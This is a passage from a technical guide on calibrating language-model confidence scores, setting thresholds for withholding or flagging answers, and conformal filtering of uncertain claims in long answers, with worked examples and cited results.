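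Software settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *Pinocchio* fits Platt scaling with scikit-learn's ordinary logistic regression. It uses the stated confidence rather than its log-odds as input and sets C = 1.0, which penalizes steep slopes. On the 200 answers in the example, that penalty would flatten the corrected scores to 0.78, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.57. A larger C weakens the penalty, and a larger calibration set reduces its effect.

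The developer should fit a separate correction for each model and task. Across 14 of Shen's model-task combinations, the mean expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.7 points with one shared temperature and 7.2 points with a separate temperature for each combination.

### What a correction leaves unchanged

A strictly increasing correction g keeps answers in the same order of confidence. An answer with raw score c passes a threshold t on the corrected scale when g(c) ≥ t, which is the same as c ≥ g⁻¹(t). Every threshold on the corrected scale therefore has an equivalent on the raw scale that lets through exactly the same answers, so the correction can't improve coverage, the selective error rate or AUROC.

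In the running example, a threshold of 0.85 on the raw scores accepts the same 140 answers, 23 of them wrong, as a threshold of 0.65 on the scores from isotonic regression. Isotonic regression leaves the AUROC at 0.74 and lowers the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.165, entirely because of better calibration.

The developer has to convert any existing threshold. If the threshold stays at 0.85 after the correction, only the top group passes and coverage drops from 70% to 40%.

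A case from Shen's tests shows the same equivalence. Qwen2.5 14B answered a legal question about domestic violence with a stated confidence of 0.90. Platt scaling lowered this to 0.696, just under the threshold of 0.702, so the system passed the question to a person. The model's answer was wrong. A threshold slightly above 0.90 on the raw confidence would have led to the same decision.

A correction can also make a nearly useless confidence score look good. Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of the ARC-Challenge science questions correctly, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.516). Platt scaling still cut its ECE from 68.7 points to 3.0. A correction can do this by giving nearly every answer a confidence close to the model's overall accuracy.

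Correction matters when someone uses the number itself. A user who sees "97%" should know that about one in ten such answers is wrong. A system may also compare the number with a cut-off based on how harmful errors and withheld answers are. If the cut-off is 70%, a system using the raw scores in the example would give the answers in the 0.80 group, where 18 of 40 are wrong, while one using the corrected scores would withhold them. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) adds that calibration makes scores from different models comparable, so a system can send each question to the model more likely to get it right.

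Some corrections change the ranking, usually by creating ties. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced 20.2 distinct confidence values to 5.3 on average, and to one in the worst cases. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that histogram binning also created ties, which lowered AUROC. Platt scaling reverses the ranking if its fitted slope is negative. The slope was positive in all 22 of Shen's fits, but the developer should still check it.

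Temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence when it acts on the probabilities of three or more answer options instead of a single confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example in which the model assigns about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 to the options of one question and 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03 to those of another. At a temperature of 3, the top option's probability falls to 0.41 for the first question and 0.43 for the second, so the second now ranks higher. Such reversals are too rare to improve the ranking much.

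Using other information alongside stated confidence can improve the correction further. *Pinocchio* also tests a logistic regression on both stated confidence and response length, so two answers with the same stated confidence can get different scores if their lengths differ.

### Round numbers and missing logits

Models tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers, so many answers share a score, and a correction has to give all of them the same new score. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave many answers a score of 100%, and 79% of those were right, so the best a correction could do is lower them all to 79%.

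A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the developer has to replace it with a lower value before using temperature or Platt scaling. The choice of value affects the fit, because 99% has log-odds of 4.6 and 99.9% has 6.9. Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, and histogram binning uses only the bins they fall into, so neither method has this problem.

Another difficulty arises when the model writes a probability for every option, such as 97% "positive" and 3% "negative" for a movie review. Temperature scaling normally starts from logits, the unbounded numbers that a classifier computes before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) points out that using the written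 probabilities as logits applies softmax twice. Even at a temperature of 1, which should change nothing, 97% becomes 72%, and with two options no probability can exceed 73%.

This distortion also makes the fitted temperature misleading. On a set of movie reviews, the model was overconfident and should have needed a temperature above 1, but the researchers got 0.31 because the extra softmax had made it look underconfident. The remedy is to take the logarithm of each probability first:

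corrected probability of option i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

Mattei and Loureiro prove that this gives exactly the same result as scaling the original logits. The formula also makes the probabilities sum to 1, which a model's stated probabilities don't always do. If the model writes 0% for an option, the developer should replace it with a small positive number, since zero has no logarithm.

With this method, Wang and colleagues reduced the ECE of Claude 2 from 14.5 points to 7.2 on a task with 60 possible labels. On a six-label emotion task, Mixtral's ECE fell from 16.9 to 4.9. Each fit used about 2,000 graded examples, far more than are needed to fit a single temperature.

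### Words such as "likely"

Some products express confidence in words. The simplest way to correct the wording is to find out what probability readers attach to each phrase, then choose the phrase whose probability is closest to the corrected score. If readers take "almost certain" to mean 97% and "very likely" to mean 90%, the top group in the example should get "very likely".

People disagree about what phrases like "likely" mean, so *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) represents each phrase as a distribution over probabilities. Its method uses the calibration set to estimate how much the ECE would change if one phrase replaced another, then finds the replacements that reduce the ECE most without greatly changing how often each phrase appears. The result is an instruction such as "change 30% of your uses of 'likely' to 'maybe'". The method can also produce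 instructions for people. For radiologists reporting on fluid in the lungs, the recommendation was to replace "present" and "likely" with "may".

The researchers tested three models on TruthfulQA, using about 400 graded answers for each fit. Replacing phrases lowered ECE from 22 points to 10 for GPT-4o, from 25 to 4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 28 to 7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Platt scaling and histogram binning, applied to the average probability of each phrase, did about as well but produced numbers rather than words.

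The meanings of the phrases in this test came from GPT-4o. Meanings taken from a survey of people gave worse calibration, so the good results may partly reflect how models use the words. A developer writing for people should use the meanings readers give the phrases, even if the measured ECE is higher.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) corrects the wording of the whole answer. It models the confidence readers perceive in a text as a beta distribution, whose mean is the average reading and whose concentration reflects how closely readers agree. Platt scaling changes the mean and keeps the concentration fixed. If readers' confidence averages 0.90 with a concentration of 20, the distribution is Beta(18, 2), and correcting the mean to 0.75 gives Beta(15, 5). The system then rewrites the answer to express the corrected confidence. Platt scaling consistently outperformed the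 other three corrections. Since rewriting can also change facts, the developer should check that the new wording preserves the original answer.

### Writing a flag that readers can interpret

A corrected score of 0.75 describes a group of answers, so a flag can read, "About 1 in 4 answers like this is wrong." The four groups in the running example could appear as follows.

| Corrected confidence | What the user sees |
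|---|---|
| 0.90 | The answer without a flag, and a general note that about 1 in 10 unflagged answers is wrong |
| 0.75 | "Please check this. About 1 in 4 answers like this is wrong." |
| 0.55 | "This may be a guess. Almost half of answers like this are wrong." |
| 0.35 | "We don't have a reliable answer to this question." The system withholds the model's answer. |

The wording should be no more precise than the data. In the bottom group, 7 of 20 answers were right, which is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 59%. Displaying "35%" would suggest that the developer knows the rate far more precisely than they do.

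The developer should also remove the model's own expressions of confidence from the answer. Otherwise a user might read "I am 100% sure" next to a warning that almost half of such answers are wrong. Answers without a warning need the most care, because people rely heavily on plain statements.

A flag that is accurate for a whole group of answers can still hide large differences between subjects. Suppose that in the 0.75 group of 60 answers, 30 concern billing and 27 of those are right, while the other 30 concern law and 18 are right. The error rate is 1 in 4 for the whole group, but 1 in 10 for billing and 4 in 10 for law. The developer can check for this by comparing grades across subjects and, with enough graded answers in each, can fit a separate correction for each subject.

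## Setting the threshold below which answers are withheld

The same graded answers can lead to different thresholds, depending on what the developer wants. One developer knows roughly how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer and wants to minimize expected loss. Another has staff to review a fixed number of questions a day, which determines the share of questions the model should answer. A third has promised users that at most 20% of the answers they see will be wrong.

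### Minimizing expected cost

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, and withholding earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive when p, the chance of being right, is above t and zero when they are equal, so the system should answer when p is at least t. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose stating this rule in benchmark instructions, so that models are told when a guess is worthwhile. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to t = 0.5 and a penalty of 9 to t = 0.9. For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, which makes t = 0.8, to score products that search a set of documents before they answer.

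Developers may find it easier to compare the cost of an error with the cost of having a person review the question. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) derives the threshold 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error). If an error costs as much as ten reviews, the threshold is 0.9. This is the same rule as before, because compared with sending the question to review, a right answer saves the cost of one review and a wrong answer adds the cost of nine.

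The next table gives the points that each group in the running example would earn if the system answered all of it.

| Share right | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 4 (t = 0.8) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of 80 answers | 64 | 48 | 40 | 0 |
| 75% of 60 answers | 30 | 0 | −15 | −90 |
| 55% of 40 answers | 4 | −32 | −50 | −140 |
| 35% of 20 answers | −6 | −32 | −45 | −110 |

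With a penalty of 4, only the top group is worth answering, for a total of 40 points. A system using the raw scores would also answer the second and third groups, because their stated confidence is at least 0.8, and would finish with −25 points.

Brom and Weigang measured the same effect in models that choose among options supplied with each request. They counted each error as equivalent to ten reviews. For one version of Laya, an open-weight model, the cost rule led to an average loss equivalent to 0.99 reviews per question with raw scores and 0.79 after temperature scaling. For Jev, a commercial model with well-calibrated scores, the average loss was 0.248 without any fitting.

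Instead of using the formula, a developer can pick the threshold with the lowest total cost on the calibration set. This did slightly better for Jev, at 0.234. It is riskier when errors are weighted very heavily, because the choice then depends on the few errors that remain at high confidence. When an error counted as much as 100 reviews, the threshold fitted this way gave a fine-tuned Laya a cost of 0.90 per question, compared with 0.59 for the cost rule.

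Some developers instead maximize F1, a common score for classifiers. Here it equals twice the number of right answers given, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the wrong answers given, and the right answers withheld. In the running example, F1 is highest, at 0.85, when the system answers the top three groups. F1 gives no credit for withholding a wrong answer, and it treats giving a wrong answer and withholding a right one as equally bad, so it is a poor choice for any product in which errors do much more harm than withheld answers.

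### Fixing the coverage

If reviewers can handle 30% of questions, the developer sets the threshold at the score that 30% of questions fall below. This doesn't require graded answers, so the developer can use thousands of questions to place the threshold precisely. The developer then estimates the expected error rate from the 200 graded answers, which gives 16.4%.

Tied scores can also prevent a threshold from matching the reviewers' capacity. If reviewers could handle only 20% of questions, the system would have to answer a random half of the third group. About 32 of its 160 answers, or 20%, would then be wrong. Coverage also changes when users ask harder or easier questions, so the developer should keep monitoring it.

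### Limiting the selective error rate

A 20% ceiling on the selective error rate is more permissive than the cost rule with t = 0.8, because the ceiling applies to the average over everything the system answers, while the cost rule applies to each group separately. In the second group, 25% of answers are wrong, so the cost rule withholds that group. The ceiling allows it, because the first group is accurate enough to keep the combined error rate at 16.4%. A developer who cares about harm from each answer should therefore use the cost rule, and one who has to meet a published error rate should use a ceiling.

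The plug-in rule uses the most permissive threshold whose error rate on the calibration set is no higher than the ceiling. For the 200 answers, the top two groups together have an error rate of 16.4%, which is within the ceiling, but adding the third raises it to 22.8%, which is too high. The system therefore answers only the questions in the top two groups, which are 70% of the total.

The rule does not account for chance variation in the sample. If the true error rate for the top two groups were exactly 20%, a sample of 140 answers would still contain 23 or fewer errors about 17% of the time. This problem is worse with many closely spaced thresholds, because the rule then tends to stop where the observed rate just meets the ceiling, and the true rate at that point is about as likely to be above the ceiling as below it. In Brom and Weigang's main tests, the plug-in rule missed its target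 in 39% to 53% of calibration samples wherever the target restricted what the system could answer.

### Certifying a threshold

A certified threshold leaves a margin for chance. The developer chooses the ceiling α and a failure probability δ, the acceptable chance of ending up with a threshold whose true error rate is above α. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix K candidate thresholds before looking at the grades, for example from the scores of earlier, ungraded answers.
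2. For each candidate, count the calibration answers that pass it, n, and the wrong ones among them, w.
3. Compute an upper bound on each candidate's true error rate that has at most a δ/K chance of being too low.
4. Use the most permissive candidate whose bound is at most α. If none qualifies, withhold everything.

Dividing δ by K, known as the Bonferroni correction, lets the developer choose among the candidates after seeing the grades. Each bound fails with probability at most δ/K, so with probability at least 1 − δ all K bounds hold, including the one for whichever candidate the developer picks.

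There are two common bounds. With γ = δ/K, the Hoeffding bound is

w/n + √(ln(1/γ) / (2n)).

The Clopper-Pearson bound is the error rate r at which w or fewer errors in n answers would have probability exactly γ:

Σ C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = γ, summing over i from 0 to w.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers from n. The solution is the 1 − γ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and n − w, which statistical software computes directly. If every answer is wrong, the bound is 1.

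In the running example, take a ceiling of 20%, δ = 0.10 and the four possible thresholds as candidates, so γ = 0.025.

| Groups answered | Coverage | Wrong | Observed error rate | Clopper-Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top group | 40% | 8 of 80 | 10% | 18.8% | 25.2% |
| Top two | 70% | 23 of 140 | 16.4% | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Top three | 90% | 41 of 180 | 22.8% | 29.6% | 32.9% |
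| All | 100% | 54 of 200 | 27% | 33.7% | 36.6% |

With Clopper-Pearson, only the top group qualifies, so coverage falls from 70% under the plug-in rule to 40%. No group qualifies with Hoeffding, so the system would have to withhold every answer. The Hoeffding margin depends only on n, even though low error rates vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50%. At the same 10% observed error rate, the top group would need about 185 answers to qualify under Hoeffding. The Clopper-Pearson bound is never higher than the Hoeffding bound and takes little computing, so there is rarely a reason to use Hoeffding for answers graded right or wrong.

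*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that any rule that meets the ceiling must withhold answers to at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of questions, where μ is the error rate without a threshold. For the 200 answers, this minimum is (0.27 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 9%, and a rule could reach it only if every answer it withheld were wrong. The plug-in rule withholds 30% because the scores are coarse and rank answers imperfectly, and the certified rule withholds 60% because there are only 200 grades. Grading more answers can therefore allow the system to answer more questions, but answering much more than 70% would require a better score.

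The count K has to include everything the developer tries. Comparing three confidence scores at four thresholds each makes twelve candidates, so the level for each bound drops to δ/12. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes how to avoid this by choosing the threshold on one set of graded answers and certifying only that threshold on another, using the full δ. If the 200 answers split evenly, the second half would have 4 errors among the 40 answers in the top group. The Clopper-Pearson bound at δ = 0.10 would then be 19.0%, almost the same as before, no matter how many scores and thresholds the developer had tried on the first half.

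### Testing thresholds in order

The certified rule is a special case of the general method in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). For each candidate threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the ceiling α. The p-value is the probability of seeing w or fewer errors if the true rate were exactly α. In the running example, it is 0.013 for the top group and 0.17 for the top two. Only the first is below 0.025, which matches the result from the Clopper-Pearson bound.

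The Bonferroni correction loosens the bound when there are many candidate thresholds. With 1,001 thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, the bound for the top group would rise from 18.8% to about 28%. Learn then Test also allows fixed-sequence testing, which avoids this increase. The developer tests thresholds from strictest to most permissive, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure.

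The method makes a mistake only if it accepts a threshold whose true error rate is above α. This can happen only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ. With δ = 0.10, the bounds in the running example are 15.7% for the top group, which passes, and 21.2% for the top two, which fails, so the system again answers 40% of questions.

The developer has to fix the order in advance and decide where to start. Very strict thresholds let through so few answers that even a perfect record would fail, and the test would stop at once. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier, with 5,000 calibration images and a 15% ceiling, they left out thresholds that fewer than 25 answers passed. Brom and Weigang skip any threshold that would fail the test even with no errors. The sequence can also stop too soon if a cluster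 of errors at high confidence makes one strict threshold fail by chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points and dividing δ among them.

Learn then Test can also enforce several limits at once, such as one on wrong answers given and another on right answers withheld. A threshold must then pass the test for every limit.

### Results on question answering

Two recent methods apply Clopper-Pearson and Hoeffding bounds to language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) introduces one of them, CIC. Dong and Shinnou tested it with seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA, an open-ended one. They used semantic entropy from ten samples as the confidence score. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, set the threshold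 on one half and measured errors on the other.

The table gives averages for three of the models on CommonsenseQA, over the splits in which some threshold qualified.

| Model (error rate without a threshold) | Ceiling | Clopper-Pearson: error rate, coverage | Hoeffding: error rate, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B (16.8%) | 5% | 4.4%, 66% | 2.3%, 45% (81 splits) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10% | 9.2%, 87% | 8.0%, 83% |
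| Llama 3.1 8B (27.1%) | 5% | 4.1%, 39% | none qualified |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 9.0%, 61% | 7.4%, 55% |
| Vicuna 13B (34.7%) | 5% | 5.5%, 4% (14 splits) | none qualified |
| Vicuna 13B | 10% | 7.1%, 13% | none qualified |

The two bounds give similar results when many answers pass the threshold, but Clopper-Pearson has a large advantage at strict ceilings. The model's accuracy matters even more than the choice of bound. At a 10% ceiling, the method let Qwen answer most questions and Vicuna about one in eight.

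The 5.5% for Vicuna is above the ceiling. A threshold qualified in only 14 of 100 splits, probably because the calibration half of those splits happened to contain few confident errors. The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure produces a bad threshold, and splits where no threshold qualifies count as successes. It therefore gives much weaker assurance about the few splits where one does qualify. If a threshold barely qualifies after several failed attempts with other data, a developer should be suspicious of it.

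CIC's experiments also differ from its proof, which uses δ/K and thresholds fixed in advance. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou use the full δ and describe this as fixed-sequence testing. But their published algorithm tries every score in the calibration set and continues after a failure, so neither the proof nor fixed-sequence testing exactly justifies it. The average error rates are mostly below the ceiling, but a developer who wants the guarantee should either stop at the first failure or divide δ. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) similarly scans thresholds but explicitly claims no guarantee.

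*COIN* (Wang, Duan et al., 2026) uses the same bounds with a stricter rule, under which a threshold qualifies only if its own bound and the bounds of all stricter thresholds are below the ceiling. This amounts to fixed-sequence testing. Taken literally, the rule would almost never certify a threshold, because usually only one answer passes the strictest threshold, and with the paper's δ = 0.05, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 95% even if that answer is right. Any working version has to start at a threshold that enough answers pass.

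COIN's main comparison is with conformal alignment, an earlier method that trains a predictor of correctness and compares each new question with the whole calibration set. With Qwen2.5 14B on CommonsenseQA and a 15% ceiling on the error rate, COIN kept 85% of the correct answers, compared with 49% for conformal alignment. COIN also became more conservative with less calibration data, as it should. When the share of data used for calibration fell from half to a tenth, the average error rate under the 15% ceiling fell from 14.2% to 13.1% on CommonsenseQA and from 12.6% to about 10% on TriviaQA.

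In COIN's results for Vicuna 13B at a 25% error ceiling, the Hoeffding version kept 92% of correct answers, 13 points more than the Clopper-Pearson version. But the Hoeffding bound is never lower, so it cannot let more answers through on the same calibration set, and the difference must come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues count a trial as keeping no correct answers if its error rate on the test half exceeds the ceiling, and the more cautious Hoeffding bound leads to fewer such trials. Because the measure combines coverage with reliability, a developer comparing methods should look at the two separately.

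### What each guarantee averages over

Conformal abstention, from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, instead limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. In the running example, answering the top two groups gives 23 wrong answers in 200 questions, or 11.5% by this measure, while the selective error rate is 16.4%.

This measure can only fall as the threshold rises, which allows a very simple rule. The system uses the most permissive threshold for which

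(w + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α,

where N is the size of the whole calibration set. The rule adds one imaginary error to the count. For the 200 answers the values are 4.5%, 11.9%, 20.9% and 27.4%, from the strictest threshold to the most permissive. A 20% limit therefore allows 70% coverage. At a limit of 21% the system could answer 90% of questions, although 22.8% of its answers would be wrong.

The margin is so small because the guarantee applies to the average error rate over calibration sets. Suppose many developers each graded their own sample and set their own threshold. Conformal abstention keeps the average of their error rates at or below α. If four in five had an error rate of 5% and the rest had 35%, the average would be 11%, within a limit of 12%, but one developer in five would have a system far above the limit. Learn then Test with δ = 0.10 rules this out because it allows at most one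 developer in ten to exceed the limit, though it doesn't restrict by how much.

A company that sets one threshold and keeps it for a year relies on a single calibration sample, so the second promise suits it better. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), which develops a rule with an averaged promise, also says that Learn then Test may be preferable for a fixed deployment. The averaged promise is more reasonable for a company that recalibrates every week or runs many similar products, because good and bad samples can balance out.

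Both promises assume that later questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, and neither covers any particular subject or user.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Pro on puzzles about a person's schedule, using calibration sets of 10 to 3,200 questions. The confidence score was an estimate of how many of ten further samples agreed with the answer. With wrong answers limited to 10% of all questions, the largest set produced an average of 8.2% wrong answers and 11.7% withheld. With the small sets, the share withheld was erratic, falling from 50% with 15 questions to 12% with 20. This is partly because errors come in whole numbers, so the rule above allows no errors in 15 questions but one in 20.

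They also tried bounds that should hold with 95% probability. With ten calibration questions, a bound based on relative entropy can't go below 34%, so no threshold could meet the 10% limit and the system should have withheld every answer. Instead, wrong answers averaged 12.3%. The software may have answered every question when no threshold qualified. Developers should test this case, because a search that finds no valid threshold can easily return the most permissive one by default.

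### Withholding, flagging or passing to a person

After setting a threshold, the developer still has to decide what to do with the answers below it. Withholding them takes little effort but loses the correct ones. Passing the question to a person can recover these but takes staff time and delays the response. Showing the answers with a warning leaves the decision to the user, who may ignore the warning.

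Brom and Weigang suggest comparing two rules by the number of extra reviews needed for each error avoided. Moving from the plug-in threshold to the certified one sends 60 more answers to review and stops 15 errors, or four reviews for each error avoided. The stricter threshold is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than four reviews. Sending the third group to review takes 2.2 reviews for each error avoided, and sending the top group would take ten.

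A developer can use estimated losses to choose an option for each group. Suppose the loss is 10 for an unflagged error, 1 for a review and 0.3 for a user to check a flagged answer, and that checking catches half of the errors. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss is 10(1 − p) without a flag, 0.3 + 5(1 − p) with a flag and 1 with a review. In the top group, where p is 0.90, these losses are 1.0, 0.8 and 1, so a flag is best. In the second group, where p is 0.75, they are 2.5, 1.55 and 1, so a person should take over.

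Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss from a review rises to 1.5, and flagging the second group is almost as good as reviewing it. The estimate of how many errors users catch deserves the most scrutiny, because developers can easily overestimate how carefully people read warnings.

An error ceiling covers only the answers that count as given. If the developer certifies a 20% ceiling for the unflagged answers but also shows the flagged ones, the share of wrong answers that users see can be much higher. In the running example, users who are shown all 200 answers see an error rate of 27%, regardless of which answers are flagged. The developer should either state that the ceiling applies only to unflagged answers or certify a second, looser ceiling for everything shown.

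*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) studies a model that grades other models' answers. When the grader is too uncertain, it can retrieve documents and try again instead of abstaining immediately. The method sets its thresholds with Clopper-Pearson bounds.

In *CAP*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) train a policy that decides for each question whether to give one answer, offer a set of possible answers or abstain. They report that it maintains its target of 90% coverage. In conformal prediction, coverage is the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of questions answered. A short list of possible answers can help a doctor who is able to rule some of them out, but it is less useful to someone who doesn't know enough to do that.

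## Removing or softening uncertain claims in long answers

A threshold on whole answers works badly when the answers are long, because most long answers mix true and false claims. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) split biographies written by five models into single claims and found about 50 in each. If every claim had an independent 98% chance of being right, 36% of such biographies would be entirely right. A system that withheld every answer containing an error would then decline most questions, often discarding 49 true claims because of one false one.

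Developers can instead apply the threshold to individual claims, in five steps:

1. A language model splits each answer into short claims that make sense on their own. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" becomes separate claims about nationality, profession and date of birth.
2. The system gives each claim a confidence score.
3. Graders mark every claim in the calibration set true or false.
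4. The developer uses these grades to choose a cut-off, and the system keeps only claims that score above it.
5. A model joins the remaining claims into readable text.

Grading long answers takes far more work than grading short ones. Two hundred biographies contain about 10,000 claims, so most studies use a model to grade them. Even if the model wrongly marked only 2% of true claims as false, it would report at least one error in 64% of 50-claim answers that contain none. The cut-off would then be much stricter than necessary.

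### Conformal factuality

The standard way to choose the cut-off is conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. The developer sets a target for the share of filtered answers in which every remaining claim is true.

| Claim | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| She was an architect | 0.95 | True |
| She worked in Vienna | 0.90 | True |
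| She designed the city's main library | 0.70 | False |
| She was born in 1921 | 0.60 | True |
| She won a national prize in 1958 | 0.40 | False |

The lowest cut-off that removes both false claims is 0.70, the highest score of any false claim. It also removes the true claim about her year of birth. A cut-off of 0.40 would keep that claim, but also the false one about the library.

The developer finds this number for every calibration answer, using 0 for answers with no false claims, and sorts the results from lowest to highest. With n answers and a target of 1 − α, the cut-off for new answers is the number in position

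⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose nine calibration answers, including the one above, gave 0, 0, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.92. For an 80% target, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is 0.75. For a 90% target it is the ninth number, 0.92. If a new answer had the same five scores as the one about the architect, the system would keep two claims at the first target and only her profession at the second. A 95% target would require a tenth number, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to remove everything. That target needs at least 19 calibration answers, and a 99% target needs 99.

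The rule works because every new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, even though nobody has graded its claims. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other nine, its cut-off is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among all ten. The chance that it is 0.75 or lower is therefore at least 8 in 10, and if it is, a cut-off of 0.75 removes every false claim.

This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, as in conformal abstention, so results with a single calibration set can be noticeably worse. Mohri and Hashimoto hand-graded GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets, then randomly split each set of 50 in half 1,000 times. Averaged over the splits, factuality closely followed the target, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Part of that variation arose because each test half had only 25 answers.

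The guarantee holds for any score, even a random one, but a poor score removes many true claims along with the false ones. The best practical score measured agreement among samples by counting how many of five further answers contained the claim. With this score, the share of biographies without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80%, and the system kept around half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, factuality rose by about 15 points, and the system removed a quarter of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a looser target that allows a set share of the remaining claims to be false, but it helped little.

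### When little of the answer is left

Removing a single confident false claim from an answer takes a high cut-off, and a 90% target requires a cut-off high enough for all but the worst tenth of answers. That cut-off can remove nearly everything from an ordinary answer. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) gives the example of a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, where a filter with a 90% target removed almost all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer. Across the paper's medical questions, the filter kept 24% of claims on average.

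Their first remedy was to combine four existing scores into a better one, with weights chosen to keep as many claims as possible after filtering. This raised the average share of claims kept to 39%.

The second remedy, level-adaptive conformal prediction, lets the target vary between questions. The developer uses one part of the graded data to predict, for each question, the highest target that would still keep at least 70% of the claims. The developer uses the other part to fit a cut-off that depends on this target and on features of the question and answer. The system then shows the filtered answer along with that answer's probability of being free of errors. For the shingles question, that probability was 63%, and the filter kept almost the whole answer.

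Cherian and colleagues calibrated this method on 2,354 medical questions and tested it on 500, repeating the split 100 times. The stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the share of answers without errors. Most answers kept at least 70% of their claims, which the method targets but doesn't guarantee. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded each claim by comparing it with a reference answer, and a model had also written many of the reference answers.

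The 70% rule keeps the answer long by accepting more errors. More than a third of answers with a stated probability of 63% would contain a false claim, which is a lot for medical advice. The rule is more suitable when users see the probability and can check the answer before acting on it.

When Cherian and colleagues filtered claims in biographies with a single score cut-off, the error rate was higher for people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer views. Their conditional method instead fits the cut-off by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen quantile from features of the question. If the features only sort questions into separate groups, this is nearly the same as computing a cut-off for each group. The method met its target at every level of popularity by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. But the scores ranked claims so poorly that the researchers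 set the target at no more than three false claims per biography, instead of none.

Several studies from 2026 measured how useful the filtered answers are. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an empty answer counts as factual because it contains no false claims, so they also measured how often any text remained and whether it was enough to answer the question. At high factuality targets, the filter often removed too much for the answer to be useful.

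This effect can be large in retrieval systems, which search for documents before they answer. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of questions. Without filtering, the documents fully supported 56% to 76% of the answers. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to 96–97%, but kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty.

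A newer model did not solve the problem. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) included GPT-6 Luna and let the model decide what to search for next. The table shows the results at a 95% target.

| Model and questions | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with text left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
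| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

On Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches, about 98% of GPT-6 Luna's filtered answers counted as fully supported, but 83 of those 98 percentage points came from empty answers. Among the answers that still contained text, 89% were fully supported, which is below the target, compared with 65% before filtering. Developers should therefore exclude empty answers when they calculate factuality.

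The calibration sets had only 30 answers each, so the 95% target used the highest of the 30 cut-offs, which a single bad answer could set. The score was probably a larger problem. It multiplies two text similarities, one between the search query and a document and the other between the document and the claim. A false claim about the right subject can easily resemble a document as closely as a true one. The results also depend on the models' judgment, because each model graded the claims in its own answers.

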